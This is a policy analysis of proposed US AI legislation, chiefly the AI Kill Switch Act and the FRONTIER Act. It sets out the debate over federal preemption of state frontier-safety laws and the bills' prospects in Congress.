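The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push, would leave release decisions to the developer and focus on what happens after release. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Officials would have 90 days to write the rules, half the time the FRONTIER Act allows. That deadline looks ambitious given the history of the cyber reporting law.

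Officials need much less skill in predicting danger under this approach, because they can wait for evidence of harm. But in an engineered pandemic, that evidence would come far too late. A shutdown order also doesn't affect copies outside the developer's control, such as stolen or openly published weights. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could come earlier, but the Secretary would first have to recognise that a catastrophe was imminent.

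### The argument over preemption

Supporters of a single national standard mostly argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned that a patchwork of state laws would put the country behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, thinks inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. He told a panel in December that the aim was a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake, as reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

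His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. In the same analysis, the association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. At most a handful concerned frontier safety, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of the others in place, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much the act would save. The patchwork argument is also weakest for frontier safety, because the main state laws on it are nearly identical and apply to a few very rich companies.

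Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft's restrictions on state lawmakers would be "a generational mistake". He argued that states had held technology companies to account for two decades while Congress stalled. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected the industry to use the clause in court against other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

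One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The July bill has no end date, so his objection applies to it even more strongly. But Fiefia also accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. In November, the National Governors Association similarly asked the federal government to oversee national and international risks and leave states room to govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The FRONTIER Act divides the work in a fairly similar way. Some state officials might therefore accept federal control of frontier safety if the federal rules were strong and already working.

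Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. He thinks courts could then resolve direct conflicts under ordinary law, and Congress wouldn't need a broad preemption clause.

Anthropic supported all three of the state laws that the FRONTIER Act targets. Khan contrasts Anthropic's June proposal, which would give the government power to block models, with OpenAI's plan, under which the evaluator can't block any. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act without a judge's order, which Anthropic's later draft bill required. These positions all leave open when state laws should give way.

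The White House has been the most consistent opponent of state rules. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's frontier safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill did not pass. In March it asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026).

### Where the bills stand

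Congress has passed none of these bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the House Science Committee had approved 11 bills carrying most of the rest of the June package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. He had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the start of December, and she may go ahead without him.

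Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the session ends in early January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will choose the committee chairs and can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, so Trahan's version has a much better chance of becoming the starting point.

Democrats can't make it law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so they need at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto a bill that kept stronger state laws. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, including about 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including about 11. Trahan may therefore have to give up some of the state protections to get a bill signed.

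State legislatures are unlikely to wait. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to bring back his bill in Utah. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*, Obernolte argued in February that the federal government "needs to go first and define where the lanes are", but three states have already acted on frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, expects preemption to get harder the longer Congress waits, because each new state law gives Congress more to displace.
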